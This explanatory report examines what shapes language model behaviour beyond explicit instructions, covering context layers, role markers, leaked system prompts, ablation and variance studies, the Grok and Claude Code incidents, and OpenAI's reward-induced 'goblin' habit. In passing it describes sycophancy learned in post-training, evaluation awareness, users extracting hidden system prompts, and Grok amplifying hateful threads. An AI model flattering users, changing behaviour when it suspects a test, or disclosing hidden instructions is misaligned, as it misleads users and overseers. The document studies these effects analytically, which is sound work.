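# What determines language model behaviour beyond system prompts and explicit instructions

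## What a deployed model receives before it answers

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Companies use these models to build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, as well as coding tools and customer-service bots. A provider or developer tells the model how to act in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. Users add their own directions, such as "answer in French". Directions stated in either place are explicit instructions. The model's answers also depend on how its maker trained it, what came earlier in the conversation, what the product has stored about the user, and cues that nobody wrote as instructions, though descriptions of deployed models tend to cover only the instructions.

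*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that users usually cannot see the system prompt, so they may attribute a behaviour to the model itself when a line in the prompt produced it. Someone who reads a leaked system prompt can easily make the reverse mistake, finding a line that matches a behaviour and attributing the behaviour to it when the model would have behaved that way anyway.

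### How the model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the model runs again with that token added to the end. A complete answer, y, is therefore a sample from a probability distribution:

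y ~ p(y | context; weights, settings)

The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. (The definition in Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* is nearly the same: the set of tokens included when sampling.) The weights are the network's internal numbers, billions of them in a large model, which training adjusts and which stay fixed while the model answers. The settings are options that the software applies to the run, such as a limit on length. If c stands for the context, and the weights and settings stay the same, the probability of an answer of n tokens is a product:

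p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on the whole context and on the answer so far. An answer that opens with "Yes" will probably go on to justify the yes, while a second run of the same request may open with "Partly" and reach a different conclusion. One answer is weak evidence about a model, so careful studies sample many and report how often a behaviour occurs. According to *Context Engineering*, an online primer, small choices such as where a document snippet is placed can materially change the output, because every token in the context can influence every later prediction.

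Temperature is a well-known setting that affects how the network's raw scores become probabilities. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T, so the probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). If "Yes" scores one point higher than "Partly" as the opening word, the answer is about 2.7 times as likely to open with "Yes" as with "Partly" at T = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, with the same instructions and weights.

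The weights are set in two stages of training. In the first, the network learns to predict the next token in a large body of general text. In the second, called post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They train it on examples of good replies, then score replies it produces itself and adjust the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. This can teach behaviour that nobody intended. If the scores favour compliments, for example, the model may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement.

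Text in the context changes the computation for one answer without changing the model's stored weights, as ai.engineer's *context engineering* explains. An instruction therefore loses its direct influence once the application stops supplying it.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT record changes to training, system prompts and settings. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant with training to help it recognise users in distress. In January 2026 it edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. That same month it shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, accidentally cut the "Extended" option as well, and restored it on February 4. A user would have noticed that ChatGPT had changed, but not why. The weights can even change within one conversation. OpenAI has used a router that sends sensitive messages to a different model, and has moved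 paying users to a smaller model once they reached a usage limit.

### One question and the text around it

Suppose someone opens a business-advice app, uploads a document and types "Is my business plan good?" The context may contain much more than those five words. The entries below are invented, but the layers are ordinary.

| Layer | Who supplies it | What it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Provider text | The company that trained the model | The model's name, today's date, general rules |
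| Developer text | The company that built the app | "You advise first-time founders. Keep an encouraging tone." |
| Saved preferences | The user, in a settings menu | "Short answers, no jargon" |
| Memories | The product, from earlier conversations | "Left a salaried job in March to start a meal-kit company" |
| Earlier turns | The user and the model | A remark that the user meets an investor tomorrow |
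| Files and tool results | The user's upload, a search program | The plan, and a page of competitors' prices |
| Current message | The user | "Is my business plan good?" |

Memory here means information that a product keeps from earlier conversations and adds to the context of a new one. Products differ in how they select it. Conversation history means the earlier user and assistant messages from the same conversation that are still in the context. As that history grows, there is more opportunity for persona drift, a gradual move away from the character or manner the model was supposed to keep.

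Only the developer text, the preferences and the provider's rules are instructions about how to answer. The lost salary and the investor meeting are facts, but either could make the verdict softer or harsher. If one did, it would be an implicit signal, which is a feature of the context that changes behaviour without being stated as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of a file named test_utils.py, which suggests one purpose in a folder of tests and another in a program's core logic. Similarly, a business plan with suspiciously round numbers might resemble an exam question. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested, whether stated or measured internally, is called evaluation awareness.

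The harness is the software that assembles all this context, runs the model's tools and sets its options. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) distinguishes the harness (the loop that runs the model) from the scaffolding (the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from), but notes that many products use "harness" for both. The broad sense is more useful here. A model on its own has no memory between calls, so any continuity a user experiences comes from text that the harness supplies again each time.

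A harness also removes text. When a conversation in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, nears the length limit, the model summarises it and continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, states that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A model may therefore seem to disobey an instruction from the first message when it no longer has that text, and an outside observer cannot easily check whether this has happened.

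Two products with the same model can therefore behave quite differently. Anthropic notes in its guide to evaluating agents (models that use tools in a loop) that an agent's score measures the harness and the model together.

Often no one outside the provider knows the full context. OpenAI says that users may be unaware of developer and system messages, and that developers may be unaware of system messages OpenAI inserts. Developers can also submit "assistant" messages that the model didn't write, which appear in the conversation history as its own earlier replies.

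### How the layers become one sequence

The harness joins the layers end to end, so the model receives rules and questions in a single input. Role markers between the layers show where each message starts and what kind of source it came from. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these markers as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of ordinary meaning and that the model learns to parse.

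OpenAI has published the full format for gpt-oss, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. A message consists of a reserved start token (number 200006 in the vocabulary), the name of the role, token 200008, the text, and token 200007, which marks the end. For the business plan, the sequence would contain a system message, a developer message, the earlier turns and the user's question, in that order. It would end with another start token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

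In this format, the "system" message holds the model's identity, the date and similar basics, while the "developer" message holds what most people mean by a system prompt. Both count as system prompt in the sense defined above. The system message also contains a line such as "Reasoning: high", which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. At least one apparent setting therefore reaches gpt-oss as words in the context, so the equation's division between context and settings is not strict in practice. OpenAI advises developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning from the history once it has given a final answer, but not in the middle of a series of tool calls.

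There are fewer roles than layers. The scheme in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) has four chat roles (system, user, assistant and tool) and none for memories, preferences or files, so someone has to decide which role to put those in. The Model Spec describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a web page or a stored memory may arrive under the same label as the user's own words.

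Role markers differ between model families because each model learns its format during training. In an experiment on whether models flag errors, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) keeps the content identical and changes only the role marker around it, which separates the effect of the label from the effect of the words. It repeats the comparison across model families with different markers.

### Why the system prompt usually wins

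Developers intend some roles to outrank others, in an order called the instruction hierarchy, which usually places system above user. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, since revised, ranks its own fixed rules first, then system, developer and user instructions, then defaults that context can override. Tool results and the assistant's earlier messages have no authority by default.

Neumann and colleagues illustrate the order of priority with a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content and a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. They write that the system prompt would override the request. That is the intended result, but nothing inside the context enforces it the way an operating system blocks a user who lacks permission to open a file. The application's only control over priority is which role label each message gets. Both instructions then sit in the same sequence, and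 the model gives more weight to the system text only insofar as post-training made such answers more probable.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why the company's deployed models do not fully match the spec. Training may lag behind a revision, or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then act differently in a new setting. Providers add monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, which can block an answer but do not guarantee that the model follows the system prompt. How far a model follows the instruction hierarchy therefore has to be measured, commonly as a compliance rate, which is the share of instructions, or of responses, in which the model did as instructed.

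### Three meanings of "the prompt explains the behaviour"

Suppose the app calls a weak business plan excellent, and someone blames the developer's line about an encouraging tone. They could mean that the praise would disappear without the line, that the line alone would produce the praise in any model, or that differences in prompts explain some of the variation in praise across many products.

To test whether a behaviour disappears without a particular component, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes the component and measures what changes. In a hypothetical example, two models each assess 100 weak plans, with and without an encouraging line in the prompt. Model A praises 80 plans with the line and 10 without it, while Model B praises 10 either way. The line is necessary for most of Model A's praise, but it does not produce praise in every model, since it has no effect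 on Model B. A standard analysis of variance that weights the four rates equally assigns one third of the variation to the prompt, one third to the model, and one third to the interaction between them.

Now suppose that every product on the market runs Model A with the same encouraging line. The prompts don't differ, so they account for none of the variation, yet deleting the line would still cut the praise from 80 plans to 10. An instruction can also be sufficient without being necessary. An order to reply only with praise might work on every model, but it would be unnecessary for a Model C whose training had already made it praise everything.

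Ablations can miss a cause when another input has the same effect. If the developer's line and the user's saved preferences both include a request for kindness, removing only one of them may change nothing, although removing both would eliminate the praise.

*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of instructions by varying them while keeping the model, input, sampling procedure and output format fixed. In one experiment, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, under a neutral prompt and under prompts that drew attention to one of those relations. The study measured how often the verdict on the same pair changed and whether it moved towards the relation the prompt emphasised. The prompts produced measurable shifts, which is good evidence that wording can change a given model's behaviour,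 but the study was not designed to compare the effects of prompts and training. The models were also small open ones (SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B), so the size of the shifts may not carry over to the much larger models in current products.

Public incidents are harder to interpret. When Grok produced racist and hateful posts in July 2025, its maker xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues reproduce edits from that period. On July 9 xAI deleted a line that encouraged well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims, and on July 12 it added a similar one. The edits show what xAI changed and when, but not how often Grok produced hateful posts under each version or whether another company's model would have reacted the same way to the same text.

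Neumann and colleagues also cite the sycophancy of GPT-4o. OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. New text in the context can counteract even a tendency that comes from the weights, so the edit does not show that the old prompt caused the flattery.

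## What system prompts contain and how much behaviour they account for

Volunteers have built public collections of leaked chatbot system prompts. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four of these collections in *Configuration, Not Conscience* to find out what the prompts contain. The merged corpus has 407 prompts from 62 vendors, or 370 if near-identical copies are counted once.

Most of the text in the system prompts is about operating a product. The study's classifier assigned 58.0% of the words to tools and protocols, such as how to call a search function. Formatting and style accounted for 12.4%, memory and context 7.4%, safety policy 5.4%, and identity or persona 2.9%. In prompts for coding agents and autonomous agents, the share for tools and protocols exceeds 80%.

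The most forceful wording follows a similar pattern. Patsakis and colleagues searched for lines containing words such as NEVER, CRITICAL or MUST NOT and found 4,725. Of these, 639 were about tool use, 478 about editing files and code safely, and 56 about harmful content. The nine categories they report total only 2,434, so about half of the emphatic lines fit none of them.

The classifier that produced the word shares is crude. It splits a prompt into paragraph-like blocks and assigns each block to the category whose vocabulary it matches best. A paragraph that explains a search tool and then forbids using it to find someone's home address therefore counts entirely as tools or entirely as safety. When the researchers checked 48 blocks, six from each category, the classifier was right on 35, including four of six each for tools and safety. The check used automated scoring instead of human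 readers.

Those figures are too weak to support exact percentages, but the ranking probably holds. If a third of the words labelled as tools belong elsewhere, as in the small sample, tools would still make up about 39% of the corpus. Even if all the mislabelled words were about safety, safety would reach only about 25%.

The origin of the documents is a more serious weakness. Users extracted the text of 376 of the 407 files from a product or pieced it together, and nobody outside the vendors can confirm that it is complete or correctly dated. An independent copy in another collection would offer some reassurance, but 341 files have none.

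### What Anthropic publishes and what leaks

The other 31 files are prompts that Anthropic published itself. For five Claude models, the corpus contains both a published and a leaked prompt, so Patsakis and colleagues could compare them. The last column of the table below shows the share of five-word sequences in the published prompt that also appear in the leaked one.

| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Published text found in the leak |
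|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |

On average, safety takes up 34.5% of the published prompts and tools take up 17.1%. In the leaked versions, safety takes up 8.9% and tools 57.2%. Someone who reads only the published text will therefore think that Claude's prompt is mainly about safety, when the leaked text is mostly about tools.

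Safety takes up a smaller percentage of the leaked prompts, but they are longer and so contain more text about it. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1,060 words on safety in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. The difference is much larger for text about tools, with about 530 words in a published prompt and about 11,600 in a leaked one.

The high overlap for four of the models is good evidence that those leaks reproduce the published portion fairly well. It cannot confirm the roughly 17,000 additional words, which have no published counterpart. The low overlap for Sonnet 4.6 might mean the leak comes from a different version or that someone altered it.

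Leaks are especially poor evidence of how a prompt changed over time, because a line that first appears in the latest leak may have been in the prompt all along. Between successive published prompts for Claude Sonnet models, Anthropic added or removed 1,319 words on average. In a series of leaked Claude prompts covering a similar period, the average change was 15,049 words. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to instability in the leaked record and warn against reading the leaks as a history of the product.

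A prompt's length is also a poor measure of its influence. One sentence can determine how a model handles a whole class of requests, while thousands of words about a file format may never affect a conversation about business plans. Some instructions are there because the model tends to do the opposite, such as OpenAI's instruction to a coding model not to mention goblins. Of the 407 prompts, 286 contain both language asking for concise answers and language asking for long or thorough ones, though the two may apply to different situations. Patsakis and colleagues leave open whether the differences they measured change the behaviour of deployed products.

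Developers who write their own system prompt may not see all the instructions the model receives either. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported, in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, that GPT-5 appeared to receive text from OpenAI even through the API, which lets other software use the model. With no system prompt from the developer, it could still give the current date, which the weights cannot contain. Users also got the model to produce what looked like the rest of the hidden text, including guidance on formatting and a number for how wordy its answers should be. A model can invent a prompt when asked for one, so the date is firmer evidence. OpenAI has said that developers may be unaware of system messages it inserts, which makes the explanation plausible. Researchers who test a model through an API with "no system prompt" therefore know only that they added none themselves.

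### Changing the prompt while keeping the model

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how far chat assistants support their users' control over their own lives. It covers six behaviours, such as asking for missing information, correcting a false claim, and leaving a major life decision to the user. OpenAI's o3 model starts each answer at ten points and deducts points for specified faults, and the researchers convert the average to a percentage.

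One study measured the effect of system prompts by running 600 tests, 100 for each behaviour, on nine models from 2026 under four conditions. The "default" condition had no added system prompt. The "helpful" prompt was a single generic sentence asking for a helpful, accurate and respectful assistant. The "autonomy" prompt told the model to support informed choice without taking over important decisions, manipulating the user's values or encouraging dependence. The "direct" prompt told it to carry out requests efficiently and avoid "unnecessary caveats, delays, or follow-up questions".

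| Model | Default | Helpful | Autonomy | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 47.7 | 56.7 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.6 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 35.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5 | 34.1 | 38.9 | 29.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 25.1 |
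| GPT-5.4 mini | 30.9 | 30.3 | 43.1 | 28.6 |

All nine models scored highest with the autonomy prompt and lowest with the direct one. The difference between the two scores ranged from 6.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The generic sentence had very little effect, changing no model's score by more than 3.9 points and raising only five of the nine. The prompts also didn't close the gap between the two Claude models and the others. When told to support autonomy, the best model from another company still scored almost ten points below the 66.3 that Claude Opus 4.8 scored when told to do the opposite.

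The effect varied far more between behaviours. Models scored an average of 30.1 points higher on leaving important decisions to the user with the autonomy prompt than with the direct prompt, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 51.4 points higher. The average gap on correcting misinformation was 2.8 points, and four models did slightly better with the direct prompt.

Part of this contrast comes from the wording. The autonomy prompt mentions important decisions but not false claims, so it may have changed only the behaviour it named. Similarly, Sturgeon and colleagues treat the autonomy score as a measure of how a model acts when asked, which may differ from how it acts by default. A prompt telling models to check every paragraph for errors might have raised the misinformation score a good deal, but the experiment did not include one.

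A prompt can also change a behaviour it never mentions. In the same researchers' main tests, which used older models, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often asked clarifying questions. Its score for this behaviour fell when almost anything was added to the request, including a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. Other models and behaviours were not this sensitive, and the researchers did not retest that version in the later experiment.

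A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment compared system prompts with safety training. The student gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a small model without extensive safety training, system prompts containing brief guidance, general principles, detailed rules or combinations of these. The comparison model, RealSafe-R1-8B, had received additional safety training. The student tested both models on 200 harmful requests and 200 that sounded suspect but were harmless, such as asking how to write a suspicious-looking email to test a company's spam filter.

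With suitable prompts, the first model's refusal rate on harmful requests came within 5% of the safety-trained model's. It also wrongly refused about half as many harmless requests as the safety-trained model on the hardest set, and a fifth to a tenth as many on an easier one. Each of the prompts raised its refusals of harmful requests well above the level without a prompt, so prompting had a large effect on this model.

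The comparison with training is less reliable. One model is based on Qwen and the other on Llama, and the student ran each condition only three times. RealSafe was also easy to beat on false alarms, since it refused 98% to 100% of the hardest harmless requests. In a further test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the prompts increased both justified and unjustified refusals, and no style of prompt was consistently best. All of these are older models.

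Refusals are easy to count, but an instruction to be curious is harder to connect to particular acts. An experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. It left 13 copies of a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The harness sent "Begin", prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped, and never assigned a task. The agents built towers, laid out star constellations in blocks and invented a form of basketball.

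Nobody told the agents to do those things, but the harness appended a persona file called SOUL.md to the system prompt. The file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The agents had therefore been instructed to explore, though they came up with the particular games themselves.

Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without SOUL.md, but they shortened the rest of the system prompt in the same runs. Comparing these agents with the original 13 therefore cannot separate the effect of the persona file from that of the other missing text. Their comparison between models is easier to interpret. An AI judge scored the agents' first ten hours on four features of play, such as making up rules and pretending. Opus 4.7, given much the same written disposition as the smaller Haiku 4.5, accumulated about five times its score on each feature.

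### Dividing the variance between prompts, models and chance

None of these experiments gives a general figure for how much of a model's behaviour is due to its prompt. Variance decomposition seems to offer one. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. When independent influences on the scores add up, their variances do too, so each influence can be assigned a share of the total variance.

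Suppose we test two models under two prompts, and the overall average score is 50. Model A adds 10 points and Model B subtracts 10. Prompt 1 also adds 10, and Prompt 2 subtracts 10. The four combinations average 70, 50, 50 and 30. Because sampling is random, scores for repeated answers from any one combination also vary, with a variance of 100.

The models contribute a variance of 10² = 100, and so do the prompts, so the prompts' share is:

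100 / (100 + 100 + 100) = 1/3

Now swap in two more extreme prompts that add or subtract 20 points. Their variance is 20² = 400, and their share becomes:

400 / (100 + 400 + 100) = 2/3

If an experimenter picks prompts that differ more from each other, the prompts can account for a larger share of the variance in behaviour, even though the models and the randomness are the same. The share therefore describes a particular set of prompts and models, and a figure from one study does not apply to language models in general.

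Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, applied the method at scale. They asked 12 models to list unusual uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and collected 100 answers for every combination of model and wording. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas. Their statistical model writes the score of one answer as:

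score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + remaining variation

The interaction term captures cases where a prompt works better on one model than on another. The remaining variation comes mostly from sampling, but also from sources such as changes on a provider's servers.

| Outcome | Prompt | Model | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 36.4% | 40.9% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
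| Number of ideas | 4.2% | 51.3% | 10.8% | 33.7% |

Prompts and models affected originality about equally, but the prompts hardly affected the number of ideas. Haase and colleagues point out that none of the ten wordings asked for more or fewer ideas. A line such as "give exactly five" would presumably have greatly increased the prompts' effect on that number.

The 36.4% figure also depends on a few of the ten prompts. Originality rose when the prompt told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, told it to think across fields such as art and survival, or warned it against generic ideas. Four prompts with only small changes, such as reworded sentences or spelling mistakes, scored about the same as the plain request. If the experiment had used only those four and the plain request, the prompts' share of originality would have been close to zero.

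Some models' rankings depended heavily on the prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 with the "most creative person" prompt and as low as eleventh with others, whereas Gemini 3 Pro always came first or second. Testing a prompt on one model would have been a poor way to predict how it would do on another.

One prompt told the models to write ideas without titles or colons, and this unintentionally lowered the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points compared with the plain request. The models followed the instruction, with no colon in 99.99% of ideas. But many of them normally start an idea with a short title and a colon, and without that format they used similar phrasing.

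The "model" share can include effects other than training. Haase and colleagues put the wording in the user's message, added no system prompt, and kept each provider's default settings. Any hidden provider text like that GPT-5 seems to receive would therefore count as part of the model, along with its training and temperature. The data come from December 2025 and cover one creative task.

The choice of models can change the prompts' share of the variance as much as the choice of prompts can. The 36 average scores from Sturgeon and colleagues allow the same calculation, although each score covers 600 tests, so most of the sampling noise is already averaged out. Across all nine models, the models account for about 89% of the variance in those averages and the prompts for about 10%. Without the two Claude models, which score far above the rest, the models' share falls to 47% and the prompts'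 share rises to 48%. With all nine models but only the default and "helpful" conditions, the prompts' share is under 0.1%.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, used a similar decomposition to explain why automatic searches for better system prompts succeed on some tasks and fail on others. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, write 16 system prompts, then sampled 128 answers to each question under each prompt. The questions came from IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise constraints on its output, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

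Each answer is either right (1) or wrong (0). If system prompt n gives a correct answer with probability pₙ, and the average of those probabilities is p̄, the variance of a single answer is:

average of pₙ(1 − pₙ) + average of (pₙ − p̄)²

The first part comes from random sampling, and the second from real differences between prompts. If two prompts succeed 90% and 10% of the time on some question, the sampling part is 0.09 and the prompt part is larger, at 0.16. If they succeed 55% and 45% of the time, the sampling part is about 0.25 and the prompt part is only 0.0025.

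IFBench resembled the first case. Scores varied more between system prompts than between answers, and a search for better prompts raised them steadily. AIME resembled the second, and a search using all 30 problems from 2024 did not improve scores. A sentence in the prompt could plausibly help a model keep to a word limit but not find a proof step.

The small share for system prompts on AIME comes from 16 untuned prompts averaged over many problems, and a better prompt for mathematics existed outside that sample. Gao and colleagues found that a prompt that helped with one problem often hurt with another, so the effects cancelled out over the full set. When they trained on only the two problems most sensitive to the system prompt, the search produced a prompt that improved results on other reasoning benchmarks. That prompt also helped a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507.

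### Three changes to Claude Code

Deployed products rarely allow such controlled comparisons, but a company sometimes changes several things and later reports what each one did. In an April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic traced weeks of user complaints about worse answers from Claude Code to three separate changes, only one of which was in the system prompt.

The earliest change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic wanted to shorten waits so long that the program looked frozen, but users preferred better answers, and the company restored the higher default on April 7.

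On March 26 Anthropic changed the harness to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster. A bug made the harness clear the reasoning again on every later turn. The model kept losing the record of why it had chosen an approach or made an edit, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

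On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages between tool calls and of its final answers. The company had tested the change internally for weeks without finding a problem. During the investigation, it ran ablations on the prompt with a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

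A rule about length had therefore reduced the quality of code, even though the rule did not mention code. Anthropic saw the drop on only one evaluation, and only after widening its tests, so other companies could easily miss similar effects in prompts of 20,000 words. The episode does not show which of the three changes did the most damage, because Anthropic gave no comparable figures for the other two. A user who searched the system prompt in late March for the cause of the worse answers would have found nothing, because the reasoning setting and the bug were both elsewhere.

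### Grok in May and July 2025

Prompt text had much larger effects in two incidents at xAI, which secondary accounts often mix up. xAI blamed unauthorised changes for the incident in May, not for Grok's hateful posts in July.

On May 14, 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the account's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised closer monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Its statement did not include the added text, so outsiders could not test it on Grok or on another model.

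xAI blamed its own software update for Grok's antisemitic and other hateful posts of July 8. It said that a change late on July 7 to code upstream of the Grok account had put old instructions back into the prompt for 16 hours. The company reported running ablations to find the responsible lines and named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

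Together, these lines could let other people's posts set the tone of Grok's answers. According to xAI, the instruction to match the context led Grok to reinforce hateful remarks in a thread when it should have refused. The prompt itself contained no hateful opinions, and the same instructions might have done little harm in a friendly thread.

xAI also described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. Its ablations, if it ran them well, would support a narrower claim, that this model would not have produced the posts without those lines. xAI released neither the number of answers it sampled nor the rates of hateful replies with and without each line.

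Observers suspected the "politically incorrect" line because xAI deleted it from its public prompt file while the scandal was still in the news. The company later blamed three other lines, which it said had entered through upstream code. If this account is correct, people who read the official prompt at the time were looking at the wrong text.

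## Habits from training that no instruction asks for

The instructions OpenAI published for its coding agent, Codex, tell GPT-5.5 never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the question. The rule, reproduced in Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, appears twice. Users had not asked for goblins, and a reader could not tell from the prompt alone why OpenAI needed to forbid them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's habit of mentioning them to a reward used in training.

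### A reward meant for one personality

ChatGPT users could once pick a "Nerdy" personality from a menu, which added a system prompt that began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". The prompt also included an instruction to undercut pretension through playful language. The passages OpenAI has published from the prompt do not mention creatures.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find this especially alarming.

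GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and this time OpenAI compared personalities. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A playful prompt might produce playful metaphors in any model, so these figures alone don't show that training was the cause. OpenAI therefore examined its reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards high-scoring answers. It compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with those words higher. Because the compared answers came from the same task, goblins appearing more often in easy tasks can't explain the difference. The percentage is a share of datasets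 and doesn't measure how much the words raised the scores.

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same relative proportion in answers written without that prompt. In an invented example, if the rate under Nerdy tripled from 2% to 6%, the rate elsewhere might have tripled from 0.02% to 0.06%. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. A reward that never scores those other answers does nothing to prevent this.

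Later training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which it rewarded playful answers, some of those answers contained goblins, and the model began to write more of them. The company reused model-written answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples, so the model became still more inclined to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

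GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, because the personality's prompt had amplified the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so it did not need the prompt to show the habit.

By the time GPT-5.5 was ready for testing in Codex, OpenAI knew what caused the goblin mentions. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit. A line in the prompt could change the finished model's behaviour immediately, so OpenAI added one prohibiting the mentions. It also published a command that starts Codex without the line, for users who want the mentions back. Anyone could use this command to test the line's effect, but OpenAI didn't report how often the model mentioned goblins with and without it.

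All of this comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot inspect the rewards, datasets or traffic. OpenAI does not report training a model without the Nerdy reward to test whether the goblin habit would still appear, and it doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. Gizmodo offers some outside evidence that the habit exists. It describes chat logs posted by Barron Roth, a Google employee, in which an agent running GPT-5.5 used "goblin" several times in one day, though the logs don't show where the habit came from.

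### When a habit stays with its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins. Each training run used one system prompt, and the researchers then tested the model under that prompt and others. Llama, when trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in 50.5% on average under the others. One of the others prohibited mentioning goblins, in almost exactly the same words as the Codex prompt.

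When the training prompt was instead the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that sentence than under the other prompts, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, but Zhao and colleagues used much smaller models and taught the habit by example, without a reward.

Training history may also matter. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the training under one of three other prompts. The average gap between the training prompt and the rest was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. If OpenAI's models already had a general habit of mentioning goblins, perhaps from recycled answers, the effect of later rewards under the Nerdy prompt could have spread more easily to other prompts,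 though nobody outside the company can test this.

Across 120 trained models, spanning four behaviours and 15 prompts, habits tended to spread further when the training prompt left the model's internal activity close to that of its default assistant character. The correlation between distance from the default and how narrowly a habit spread was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Spread can also be useful. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly.

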